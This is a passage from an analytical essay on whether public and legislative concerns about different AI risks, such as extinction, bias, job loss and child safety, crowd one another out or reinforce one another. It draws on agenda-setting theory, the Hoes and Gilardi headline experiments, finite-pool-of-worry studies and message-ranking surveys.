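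A regulator can have the same effect as a committee. Britain's Online Safety Act owes much to the campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm on social media. The act gave new powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can extend its codes of practice without another act of Parliament. In 2026 the government moved to bring AI chatbots under the act, after people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make intimate fake images. An institution built for social media made it easier to act on an AI harm. It is much less useful to people who fear losing control of AI, because it regulates online content.

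### Precedent

Kingdon used the word "spillover" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* to describe how success on one issue makes action on a neighbouring one more likely. Politicians expect to be rewarded for repeating a formula that worked. The coalition that won can move on to the next bill and argue from precedent.

Kingdon's leading example was the deregulation of American transport. Congress ended most federal control of airline fares and routes in 1978, then loosened its control of trucking and the railways in 1980. The dates mostly fit his account, but Congress had already begun to deregulate the railways in 1976, so the airline law did not start railway deregulation. High inflation and broad agreement among economists also favoured deregulation in all three industries. The trucking law is the best evidence of the three, because its supporters had to overcome strong opposition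 from trucking companies and the Teamsters union, and could point to what had happened with airlines.

Federal safety laws followed a similar sequence, covering cars in 1966, coal mines in 1969 and workplaces in general in 1970. That order doesn't show that each law led to the next. In November 1968 an explosion at a mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 people, and that disaster would have put mine safety before Congress even without the car law. The car law may have shaped Congress's response or sped it up without having drawn attention to mine safety.

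In both sequences, Congress applied much the same remedy to one industry after another. By this logic, a law that makes companies test chatbots for risks to children would be a useful precedent for testing models for other dangers. It would be a poor precedent for limiting the size of models, which is a different kind of rule with different opponents.

Governments also follow precedents set by other governments. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones describe new approaches to tobacco and welfare that other governments copied until policy had changed across the country. This is positive feedback, in which one change makes further changes more likely. But these governments were copying a response to the same problem, so the cases are better evidence that one state's chatbot law will lead to chatbot laws in other states than that chatbot laws will lead to a law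 on extinction risk.

Acting on an issue can lower the chance of acting again in the same area, an effect DeGolia calls "crowding out." Legislators who have just passed a popular law on chatbots and children, for example, may feel that they have dealt with AI for the year.

### When remedies conflict

A remedy is most likely to address two concerns when it acts on something they have in common, such as the secrecy of a developer's test results. It is less likely to do so when it acts on a particular group of users. Common Sense Media wants to keep chatbots that are good at forming emotional attachments away from children. As Transformer notes, that would do little for adults and even less about wider dangers. Weiss also strongly supports age assurance, or checks on users' ages, which may require everyone to hand over identity documents or a scan of their face. That is bad for privacy. In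 that case the conflict is between two present harms and does not involve catastrophic risk.

The larger risks also conflict with each other, because a measure that reduces one can increase another. Mowshowitz thinks these conflicts are worse than those between extinction risk and everyday harms. People who fear that one company or government will use AI to seize power may want many groups to have powerful models, while those who fear losing control of AI tend to want few such models, under close supervision.

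A remedy that sounds the same for two concerns may differ in practice. An auditor might test a companion chatbot for risks to children by posing as a lonely teenager for several weeks, but would need virologists to test a model for help with biological weapons. A law that covers only the developers of the largest models would suit the weapons test, but it could miss a small firm that builds a companion on top of someone else's model. The two tests can still share rules on access, publication and penalties. The time a joint law saves depends on how much the tests have in common, and the 50 hours out of 60 in the example above may be too high.

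Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is glad that policymakers take child safety seriously but worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal requirements for companies to be open about their safety and security practices and have auditors check whether those practices work, with risks to children handled inside that framework. He therefore accepts that the concerns share a remedy but doubts that a series of narrow laws will add up to it. The form of the first law matters because a general duty to test can cover new risks later, while a ban on one kind of product for one age group would leave lawmakers needing a new law for each new risk.

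Some people who want to halt the development of more powerful AI argue that a halt would also slow job loss and give society time to deal with deepfakes, whereas making today's products fairer would not stop the race to build more powerful systems. Richards and colleagues said nearly the opposite, that work on present problems helps with future ones but not the reverse. Each side has noticed the spillover from its own remedy, but a halt would do nothing for a person whom an existing hiring program has already rejected, and making that program fairer would do little to contain a superintelligent system.

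### When opponents are the same

AI companies oppose many of the rules that different campaigners want, which gives the campaigners a reason to cooperate but not a shared programme. By the spring of 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, water and noise. A company can satisfy such a group by paying for its own power or building somewhere else, and neither step changes what its models can do. Someone who fears extinction may still welcome the delay, even though the campaign has another purpose. People can block a project together without agreeing on anything except that they don't want it, but to pass a law on testing they have to agree on its contents.

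A concern can also suffer from its association with another. Mowshowitz complained in 2025 that the Trump administration's dislike of AI ethics had spread to the word "safety", so that officials who might have listened to arguments about extinction stopped listening when they heard it. If he was right, hostility passed from one concern to another through their shared object, and one would have displaced the other without any shortage of time or space. This is one campaigner's impression, and officials may have had other reasons to be unreceptive, such as a wish to keep the industry growing.

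### When AI itself becomes more important

All AI concerns could rise together simply because AI matters more. Suppose that the number of stories on present harms each week is T + u and the number on catastrophic risk is T + v. T is the part that depends on how prominent AI is in general, while u and v are whatever is particular to each concern. If T is unrelated to u and v, then

Cov(T + u, T + v) = Var(T) + Cov(u, v)

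where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

Suppose Var(T) = 9, Var(u) = Var(v) = 4, and the two concerns compete, so that Cov(u, v) = −3. Among weeks when AI is equally prominent, the correlation between the two kinds of story is −3/4, or −0.75. Across all weeks, it is (9 − 3)/(9 + 4), or about +0.46. In a simple count of stories, the two concerns would therefore tend to rise and fall together, even though they compete for space.

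Measuring attention as shares of a fixed total makes issues appear to compete, while measuring the absolute level of attention to each issue in a fast-growing subject makes them appear to reinforce each other. Peng and Zhu's finding that some national issues reinforce each other is open to a similar doubt, because outside events can raise concern about two issues at once.

The obvious correction is to compare only weeks with the same total AI coverage (T), but this can hide real spillover. If a lawsuit over a teenager's death makes editors more interested in AI, and they therefore run stories on extinction, the lawsuit has raised attention to extinction by raising T. Holding T fixed removes the effect that the shared-object argument predicts. Better evidence would come from an event that concerns only one risk, such as the filing of that lawsuit. If coverage of extinction then rose above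 the level expected from earlier weeks, with no new model or other AI news to explain it, the spillover position would have good support.

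## The case that it depends on the stage of policymaking

People who hold the third position argue that whether AI concerns compete depends on how each institution works. Agencies and committees can work on many concerns at once, so the concerns need not compete there and may help one another. They do compete once they reach party leaders and full chambers, which take up only a few subjects at a time. Even if newspaper coverage of extinction rose after a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a legislature with time for only one AI bill might behave quite differently.

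This position rests on the theory that Jones and Baumgartner (2005) set out in *The Politics of Attention*. It starts from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people pursue their goals sensibly but have a limited ability to take in and weigh information. The tightest limit is on attention, since a person can consciously attend to only one thing at a time, or at most a few. Governments consist of people and have a similar difficulty. While Congress argues about taxes, public health problems may build up without anyone in charge noticing.

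### Many committees, one floor

Organisations get around this limit through parallel processing, in which different parts of the organisation handle many issues at the same time. American government does this in what political scientists call subsystems, which are communities of officials, committee members and interest groups that deal with one policy area, mostly out of public view. Congress as a whole and the president process prominent issues serially, handling one or a few before moving on to the next.

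One committee can examine biased hiring software on the same morning that another hears from virologists about biological weapons, without either losing time to the other. But if both produce bills, the leadership has to decide which one reaches the floor first.

This explains why AI concerns need not compete early on, but not why they would reinforce one another. Baumgartner and colleagues expect subsystems to have little influence on one another because each is insulated, so two AI concerns in separate committees might not affect each other at all. Reinforcement is more likely if they share a committee, or once one of them has drawn enough attention to bring in outsiders.

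The amount of parallel work a government can do also changes. Congress held 766 hearings in 1947, 2,232 in 1979 and 1,206 in 1998, and the number fell substantially after Republicans won both houses in 1994. Agencies may now be losing capacity too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes the federal government cutting its expert workforce while the Supreme Court reduces the independence of its agencies. The court also increasingly requires Congress to authorise major policy choices in clear terms. Caputo is not writing about agendas, but these changes would let specialists settle fewer AI concerns at the same time, and more concerns would have to wait for Congress. He thinks agencies could recover some of this capacity by using AI themselves.

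### Why policy stays still and then jumps

Baumgartner and colleagues call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. The monopoly depends on a favourable policy image, a simple way of describing the policy that most people accept. If someone complains, the specialists in the subsystem make a small adjustment and the pressure subsides. This negative feedback keeps policy steady.

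Civilian nuclear power had such a monopoly in the 1950s, when Americans associated it with progress and technical expertise. By the 1960s they also associated it with environmental damage, unsafe workplaces and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the monopoly later began to collapse. This is a useful precedent for the claim that concerns about one technology can reinforce one another. Worries about workers' health and about nuclear war are very different, but both counted against nuclear power's favourable image, and the people who held them didn't have to agree on a remedy.

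Once people dispute the image of a policy, positive feedback can take over. Newcomers join the argument, most of them wanting change, and their arrival attracts others. Politicians also watch one another and may act because their colleagues are acting. In early 2002, after a series of corporate scandals, members of Congress all became concerned at about the same time about how companies were run. Only a year earlier, the head of the agency that regulates financial accounting had talked of making the agency friendlier to accountants.

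A jump in policy doesn't have to follow a large event. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to dropping grains of sand on a pile, where one more grain may do nothing or may start a landslide. They expect an upheaval in some area of policy at almost any time, but accept that they can't predict which area will be next or how the upheaval will end. The theory therefore can't be used to predict whether the next jump in AI policy will start with children, jobs or weapons.

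### One concern on its way to becoming law

Suppose criminals use cloned voices to pose as people's relatives and ask for money. At first, a consumer-protection agency collects complaints, a telecoms regulator studies how to trace the calls, and a banking committee holds a hearing on refunds. Specialists working on hiring software and biological weapons lose nothing to this work, and they may gain a little if an adviser who learned about AI models for the banking hearing later helps another committee.

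Then thousands of pensioners lose their savings to fraud in one weekend. The story leads the news, and legislators who have never worked on AI want to act. Musicians whose voices were copied by companies ask to testify, as do trade unions and people who fear a catastrophe, because a hearing on dangerous AI has room for all of them. Each group's concerns now get more attention than they would have without the fraud.

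The concerns helped one another get a hearing, but they compete for space once the sponsors draft a bill. Party leaders offer enough floor time for only one bill, so the sponsors have to decide how to define the problem. If they define it as fraud, the bill will make banks refund the victims and phone companies verify callers, but it won't help the musicians or include tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons. If they define it as unsafe AI, the bill will make developers test their models before release. Those tests might cover weapons, but the pensioners could wait a long time for their money.

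Reporters move on to other topics after a law passes, but any office the law created keeps working. Similarly, Jones and Baumgartner found that in the United States, congressional attention to crime and spending on it continued after the press and the public had lost interest.

### Measuring stillness and jumps

If a government responded to every problem in proportion to its severity, the yearly changes in its spending would roughly follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, because the sum of many independent influences tends towards that shape. A government that ignored most problems and overreacted to a few would instead make many changes close to zero, a few enormous ones and not many in between.

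Kurtosis is a statistic that can tell these patterns apart. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / [average of (x − mean)²]²

The normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. Higher values usually mean that more of the variation comes from a few extreme changes. Here are ten years of budget changes at two invented offices:

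| | Yearly changes (%) | Mean | Variance | Average fourth power | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 3, −1, −5, 1, 3, −3, 1, −1, 5, −3 | 0 | 9 | 157.8 | 1.9 |
| Office B | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 9, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 9 | 657 | 8.1 |

The two offices have the same mean and variance, but B's budget falls slightly every year except one, when it rises sharply. That year accounts for 6,561 of the 6,570 in B's sum of fourth powers. Doubling all of B's changes would leave its kurtosis at 8.1, because kurtosis depends on how concentrated the changes are, not on their overall size. No set of ten numbers can have a higher kurtosis than B's, so a real test needs far more data. Jones and Baumgartner pooled about 3,000 yearly changes in categories of federal spending.

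They also ran simulations to see what could produce such a pattern. In one, a decision-maker responded to five indicators of a problem. With equal weight on each indicator, the responses had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to that of a normal curve. When one indicator had 80% of the weight, kurtosis rose to 5.65, although the indicators had not changed. Narrow attention can therefore produce jumps even if nothing obstructs action.

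Another simulation added institutional friction, meaning anything that makes it harder to act, such as needing a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. The simulated government responded fully only when pressure passed a high threshold. Below that, it gave 40% of a full response, and the rest carried over to the next period. The incoming signals had a kurtosis of about 3, while the responses had a kurtosis of 371.

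If friction matters this much in practice, jumps should be more extreme at the stages where acting is harder. Jones and Baumgartner tested this on American records from the late 1940s to the 1990s. They measured how much each of 19 subjects' share of news stories, of hearings and of laws changed from year to year.

| Series | Kurtosis | How fast larger increases become rarer |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times stories | 10.2 | 0.89 |
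| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.65 |
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.58 |
| Laws | 23.8 | 0.45 |
| Federal budget authority | 85.3 | Fits a different curve, with more extreme changes |

(Budget authority is the legal power that Congress gives agencies to commit money. A lower number in the last column means that very large increases are more common.)

Budgets are the most extreme by either measure. The result for laws is less clear, because their kurtosis is lower than that of hearings, and the prediction was that it would be higher. Jones and Baumgartner trust the last column more, where the order is as they expected, because a few extreme values can distort kurtosis. But small numbers may explain some of the difference between laws and hearings. Each subject had an average of about 18 laws and 42 House hearings a year, so a few extra laws make a larger percentage change than a few extra hearings.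 The finding on budgets doesn't have this weakness, and researchers have found the same pattern in Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium.

These figures are good evidence that policy moves in jumps, but not that issues compete more at later stages, because they don't measure which subjects lost attention when another gained it. They also don't distinguish between the possible causes, since friction, narrow attention and imitation among politicians can all raise kurtosis.

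Other evidence shows more directly that hearings match public priorities more closely than laws do. Baumgartner and colleagues compared government activity with Gallup's polls on the most important problem. On average across subjects, public priorities had a correlation of 0.32 with hearings and 0.30 with bills, but only 0.13 with laws. The contrast was sharper in Jones and Baumgartner's statistical models of crime policy, which used measures such as the crime rate, public concern and news coverage. These models accounted for 71% of the variation in hearings on crime, but only 3% of the variation in laws. Similar models of economic policy accounted for 78% of the variation in hearings and 43% in laws.

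Public concern may have less influence on AI policy than these averages suggest. Across all the kinds of government activity Baumgartner and colleagues studied, the average correlation was close to zero for commerce and for science and technology, two categories that might cover much of AI policy. It was about 0.37 for economics and for defence. Public concern about AI might therefore get a stronger response if people saw AI as a threat to their jobs or to national security.

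DeGolia's finding about energy hearings and environmental laws suggests that related subjects can rise together even when Congress is passing laws, so subjects may not always compete at that late stage. The same could happen with AI if Congress passed several AI laws in one session, or a single law covering several concerns.

### One subject, one definition

A jump in attention can bring a subject to the top of the agenda while some parts of it stay neglected. Jones and Baumgartner argue that people faced with a complicated choice often judge it by a single aspect, especially when emotions are high. In 2004, CBS News broadcast pictures of American military police abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Evidence of wider problems had been available for months, including reports on interrogations at Guantánamo Bay and a Red Cross study of several Iraqi prisons. The pictures dominated discussion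 in Congress and the news for days, but they drew more attention to one prison than to the general policy on prisoners. A scandal over one company's chatbot could narrow the debate about AI in the same way.

The division of attention within a subject can also shift over decades. The number of congressional hearings on business and finance tripled between the late 1940s and the early 1990s. At the start of that period, about 60% of the time went to promoting business, for example through patents and help for small firms. By 1969 that share was below 20%, and regulation had taken up most of the rest. After 1992 Congress lost interest in the subject, and attention to regulation fell more than attention to promotion.

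So part of a subject can lose share even as the subject grows, and a decline can hit one part harder than another. These figures also complicate the third position, because they come from hearings, where competition is supposed to be mild. However, a falling share of a growing total doesn't prove displacement.

Which definition wins may depend on how much preparation its supporters have done. Jones and Baumgartner point out that a government under pressure can either study a problem afresh or use a solution it already has, and using an existing solution takes less attention. Agencies and interest groups keep such solutions ready. In the fraud example, a finished bill on bank refunds would have an advantage over a promising idea for testing AI models, even if more people at the hearing had asked for the tests.

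### Is salience worth having?

Anton Leicht takes a related view in *Seductive Salience* but draws a more drastic conclusion. Leicht thinks high salience makes AI policy volatile and imprecise, whereas many campaigners assume that if the public cares more about AI, politicians will take an interest and pass better laws. Leicht expects politicians to connect AI to whatever they already campaign on, such as corporate power, the cost of living or culture. The fate of an AI bill will then depend much more on how voters feel about those subjects than on whether the bill would work.

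If he is right, counting the concerns that get attention is the wrong way to judge success. Extinction, job loss and harm to children could all get more attention in the same year without leading to a law that does much about any of them. In that case, national politics in general, rather than another AI concern, would displace careful policy.

One of Leicht's examples is the fight over proposals in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Musicians in Nashville and people who fear extinction from AI were among the many who opposed this moratorium, and they defeated it without needing to agree on much else. Now that the question is what Congress should do instead, he sees the coalition dividing because its members want different things. This fits the third position well. But as with the groups opposing data centres, the coalition may be dividing partly because it has moved from blocking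 a measure to writing one, and not only because the stage has changed.

He advises keeping salience low for policies that need precision, such as safety rules for the most advanced models and international treaties. He argues that a crude rule on advanced models could lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public would have less control over them. For subjects that will become prominent anyway, such as job losses, he recommends preparing workable policies in advance and explaining them to the politicians likely to need them.

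One objection is that some measures cannot pass without public pressure, and Leicht partly grants this. He says large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs would need it, and he calls it rational for supporters of regulation to seek publicity if companies refuse every compromise. The disagreement is therefore largely about what quiet negotiation can achieve. Suppose negotiation would produce a rule with a benefit of 2, while a public campaign has a one-in-four chance of producing a law with a benefit of 10 and otherwise ends in a bad law with a benefit of −2. The campaign's average benefit is 1 (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2), so negotiation is better. But if companies can block any rule negotiated in private, negotiation has a benefit of 0 and the campaign is better.

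Leicht expects companies to compromise because they fear the harsher laws that an angry public might demand. That fear is reasonable only if someone can arouse the public, so his quiet negotiations depend partly on other people being willing to campaign publicly. Jones and Baumgartner also give a reason to doubt that specialists left alone will make large changes. They call leaving policy entirely to subsystems "government by the self-interested", which only a rise in salience can correct. Leicht answers that supporters of AI regulation are well funded and well connected in Washington, unlike the small groups that once fought the tobacco industry.

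He wants the AI industry and supporters of regulation to use their political money to keep some subjects out of public debate for a while, and he admits he is troubled that this would delay the public's say. He argues that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, after which voters can judge the results, and he would give them at least until the next presidential election. That is a fair defence of the representatives, whom voters can remove, but a weaker one of the companies and campaigners who would be paying to keep those subjects out of debate, because voters can't remove them and may not know what they have done.

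## Does worry about one AI risk reduce worry about another?

The number of dangers a person can worry about has no limit as definite as a legislature's timetable. If the displacement position still holds for individuals, someone who reads that AI might cause human extinction should become less concerned about biased software or lost jobs. If the spillover position holds, the same reader should become more concerned about both. The third position predicts less about individuals, because the bottleneck it describes is in party leaderships and full chambers.

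*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that directly tested the displacement prediction with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

### Three experiments with headlines

Participants in three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that what the three groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

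In the first study, on 1 February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They called this measure capability, but came to suspect that it mixed up how probable a harm is with how serious it would be. So in the second study, that May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons gave each outcome separate ratings from 1 to 10 for its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. The third study, in June, used all three measures with 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part in more than one study.

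Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not tailor them to the results. But they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and even if the headlines had no effect, about three of those tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The article therefore reports adjusted p-values. An ordinary p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment raises it to account for the number of tests.

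The existential headlines had these effects:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
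| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(A value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.)

The headlines made participants somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause existential harm, so participants had not ignored them. If that belief reduced concern about present harms, most of the values in the lower seven rows should be negative. Six are positive, although only the first positive value is clearly distinguishable from zero.

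The exception is the −0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. This might be a contrast effect, since a biased hiring program can seem minor compared with human extinction. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the conventional cut-off, but that is a weak reason to doubt the result, because 0.049 would be almost the same evidence. A better reason is that the result was +0.11 in Study 3, which used the same question with more people.

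Still, the two estimates are far apart. A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in a hundred, though one such gap is not very surprising among this many tests. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated only one of the statements about present harms, whereas Study 3's participants rated all of them. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a very mild distraction effect.

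In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if the existential statements described anything close to extinction. Perhaps people who found a scenario far-fetched gave it lower ratings on every question, including the one about its impact if it happened. If so, the impact ratings partly reflect how plausible people found each scenario, as well as how severe they thought it would be.

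### What the null results rule out

Failing to find an effect doesn't show that none exists, but the p-values can be used to estimate how large an effect the study could have missed. The Study 3 estimate for impact, +0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, implies a standard error of about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4. The intervals for likelihood and for capability on the ten-point scale have lower bounds that are similar or higher. A fall of more than about 0.2 points is therefore hard to reconcile with any of the three results.

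Reading five alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or jobs, but the critics of 2023 had a slower effect in mind. If each such reading session lowered concern about present harms by 0.05 points and the effect lasted, twenty sessions would lower it by a full point, yet an experiment of this size could not detect the effect of any one session. Equally small increases could also accumulate, or the effects might wear off within a day. An experiment with only one session can't distinguish between these possibilities.

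The control group had probably heard about extinction risk too, since by 2024 the Center for AI Safety's statement was months old and had received wide publicity. The experiments therefore measure the effect of hearing somewhat more about extinction risk, rather than the effect of the subject being raised at all.

Another difficulty is that the ratings measure beliefs about AI rather than worry. A retired person may rate job losses as very likely without worrying about them. Hoes and Gilardi's three main measures don't test whether people who believe AI could cause a harm also worry about it, though it is natural to assume they do.

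The article's title is stronger than the conclusion in its results section, which is only that there is no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, which is about as much as the data support.

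Zvi Mowshowitz drew a stronger conclusion from these results. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he wrote that the existential headlines seemed clearly to increase concern about present harms, at least as much as headlines about those harms did. Study 1 supports the claim that concern increased, while Study 3 provides only weak evidence for it. The comparison between headlines, if correct, makes both displacement and spillover harder to rule out. If even headlines about bias barely changed opinions on bias, people had probably already made up their minds, and an experiment would then struggle to detect either effect.

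One reader of his post thought the result might hold for people who know the subject slightly but not for committed members of either camp, some of whom openly dismiss the other side's concerns. That is plausible, and it would matter because the committed members write the bills and run the campaigns.

The other reader pointed out that the finding runs in only one direction. Existential headlines did not reduce concern about present harms, but headlines about present harms might still reduce concern about extinction, which is what people who fear a catastrophe complain about. The experiment could test this, since one group read only about present harms, but the article's regressions cover only the existential headlines. There is some reason to expect the two effects to differ, because participants already thought present harms likely, and a belief based on familiar examples may be harder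 to weaken than one based on an argument about future machines.

### The finite pool of worry

In the 1990s, long before anyone applied the displacement argument to AI, Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, suggested a version of it. She proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one danger worries them more, others worry them less. She was trying to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Researchers call this idea the finite pool of worry and have mostly tested it on climate change.

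Early evidence favored the hypothesis. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review a study of Argentine farmers whose political concerns declined as their concern about the climate grew. They also cite research in Britain and the United States that found less concern about climate change after the 2008 recession. But a recession also changes what politicians talk about and makes a carbon tax harder to afford for people who have lost their jobs, who may then start to doubt the problem because they can't afford the remedy.

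COVID-19 was a harder test because it was enormous, sudden and unrelated to the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. If people had only a small, fixed pool of worry, their concern about the climate should have dropped sharply.

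Concern about climate change hardly changed. Three of four measures of how serious participants thought it was showed no significant difference. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Participants were, if anything, slightly more convinced than before that climate change was real and that people were causing it. Evensen and colleagues also asked which was the bigger threat to the future, climate change or COVID-19. For the United Kingdom, 42% chose climate change and 43% COVID-19, while for the world the figures were 55% and 33%.

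Meanwhile, people in the United Kingdom tweeted about the climate much less. In the year before the pandemic, 0.145% of the tweets that Evensen and colleagues could place in the country contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, 0.064% did. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.5% of the total, and if they had displaced every other subject in proportion, the climate's share would have fallen only to about 0.143%. That 1.5% excludes tweets about lockdowns or face masks that didn't use the word "covid". Lockdown also stopped mass climate protests, which left less to tweet about, so some of the decline may have had little to do with limited attention.

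Weber took part in the most thorough test. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguished the hypothesis that people have a limited amount of worry from the hypothesis that they have a limited amount of attention, which earlier work had often treated as one. They studied the pandemic in the United States, Italy and China. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), a poster on the same project, describes the data as about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

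As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about climate change did not. The poster reports the same for terrorism. When a person became more worried about the virus, they also tended to be more worried about the climate, a pattern the poster calls "worry begets worry". Some people thought the two threats were connected, but this did not fully explain the pattern.

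The slogan goes further than the evidence. Someone who is sleeping badly or has lost a relative may rate every danger higher on that month's questionnaire without one fear having caused another. The published article concludes only that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry, which is still notable because the hypothesis's originator co-wrote it.

News and Twitter coverage of the virus rose together with coverage of the economy and unemployment, while coverage of the climate and terrorism fell. The pandemic was visibly destroying jobs, so stories about one often covered the other, much as reporters in Zhu's study brought the recession into stories about the Gulf. It is unclear whether most readers connect AI job loss and extinction in this way or see them as separate, like the virus and terrorism. Based on factor analysis, a method for finding which answers go together, Hoes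 and Gilardi treated existential risks and present harms as distinct subjects in participants' minds.

Other studies from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine disagree with one another, but mostly about small effects. Among the studies Błaszczyk and Dyczek reviewed, one found a small decrease in concern about the climate in Norway during the pandemic, and another found an increase across several European countries. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues found that an index of how often Americans shared links about the climate on Facebook fell by 80%. As in Britain, people's discussion of the climate fell much more than their worry about it.

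An experiment by Genschel and colleagues, which the same review covers, offers more support for displacement. Europeans who read a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read a message about the climate alone. However, the experiment measured support for action, not worry, and people may keep worrying about a problem while wanting their government to deal with another one first. The second subject may also have simply diluted the message, in which case any other subject might have had the same effect. An equivalent test for AI would compare a text about bias with one about both bias and extinction. Hoes and Gilardi showed each group only one kind of headline, so their participants never saw the two concerns side by side, as newspaper readers do.

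How far the climate research applies to AI depends on which of two differences matters more. COVID-19 competed for people's attention far more strongly than five headlines could, so if it did not displace worry about the climate, talk of extinction seems unlikely to displace worry about job loss. But most Britons had been hearing about climate change for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. Opinions about AI are much newer and may be easier to change.

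### Rating risks and ranking them

All of these studies rely mainly on ratings, which let a participant give ten out of ten to bias, job loss and extinction alike. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. That is little help to an official who can work on only three of them. When the polling company YouGov asked American voters in July 2023 whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 70% agreed, but they could agree without giving up any other priority.

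Rankings force a trade-off. They can also make one appear where nobody's concern has fallen. Suppose a person rates three risks before and after reading about extinction:

| Risk | Rating before | Rating after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Deepfakes | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Extinction | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The person's ratings have all gone up, which is spillover, but job loss and deepfakes have each dropped a place in her ranking, which looks like displacement. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on what she does next. The ratings are the better guide if she is deciding how anxious to be. The ranking matters more if she has time to write only one letter to her representative, because she will now write about extinction.

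Hoes and Gilardi knew of the problem. Their 19 outcomes included rankings of the risks by impact and by likelihood, support for a petition for responsible AI, whether people signed one, and support for AI policies. Unfortunately, the body of the article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, although the rankings and the petition are closer to what critics of extinction talk fear. The data are public, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can use them to test it. A fall in rank alone would be weak evidence, for the reason given in the table, but a fall in support for regulating present harms would be much stronger evidence against the claim that nothing is lost.

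Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between messages about different AI risks. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

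Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the survey. If people picked one as the most compelling 1,400 times and as the least compelling 700 times, it would score 0.2. Since every question produces exactly one "most" and one "least", the scores must average about zero. One message can therefore score higher only if others score lower, even if people find all 18 moving.

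Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children also did well, and all three performed consistently. Existential risk ranked last, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it reached fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own five-country survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. These surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that the two worries are about equally common. But when people had to choose between messages, they chose those about jobs far more often. Fear of losing control of AI seems to be widespread but shallow, which fits with how rarely people mention AI to Gallup.

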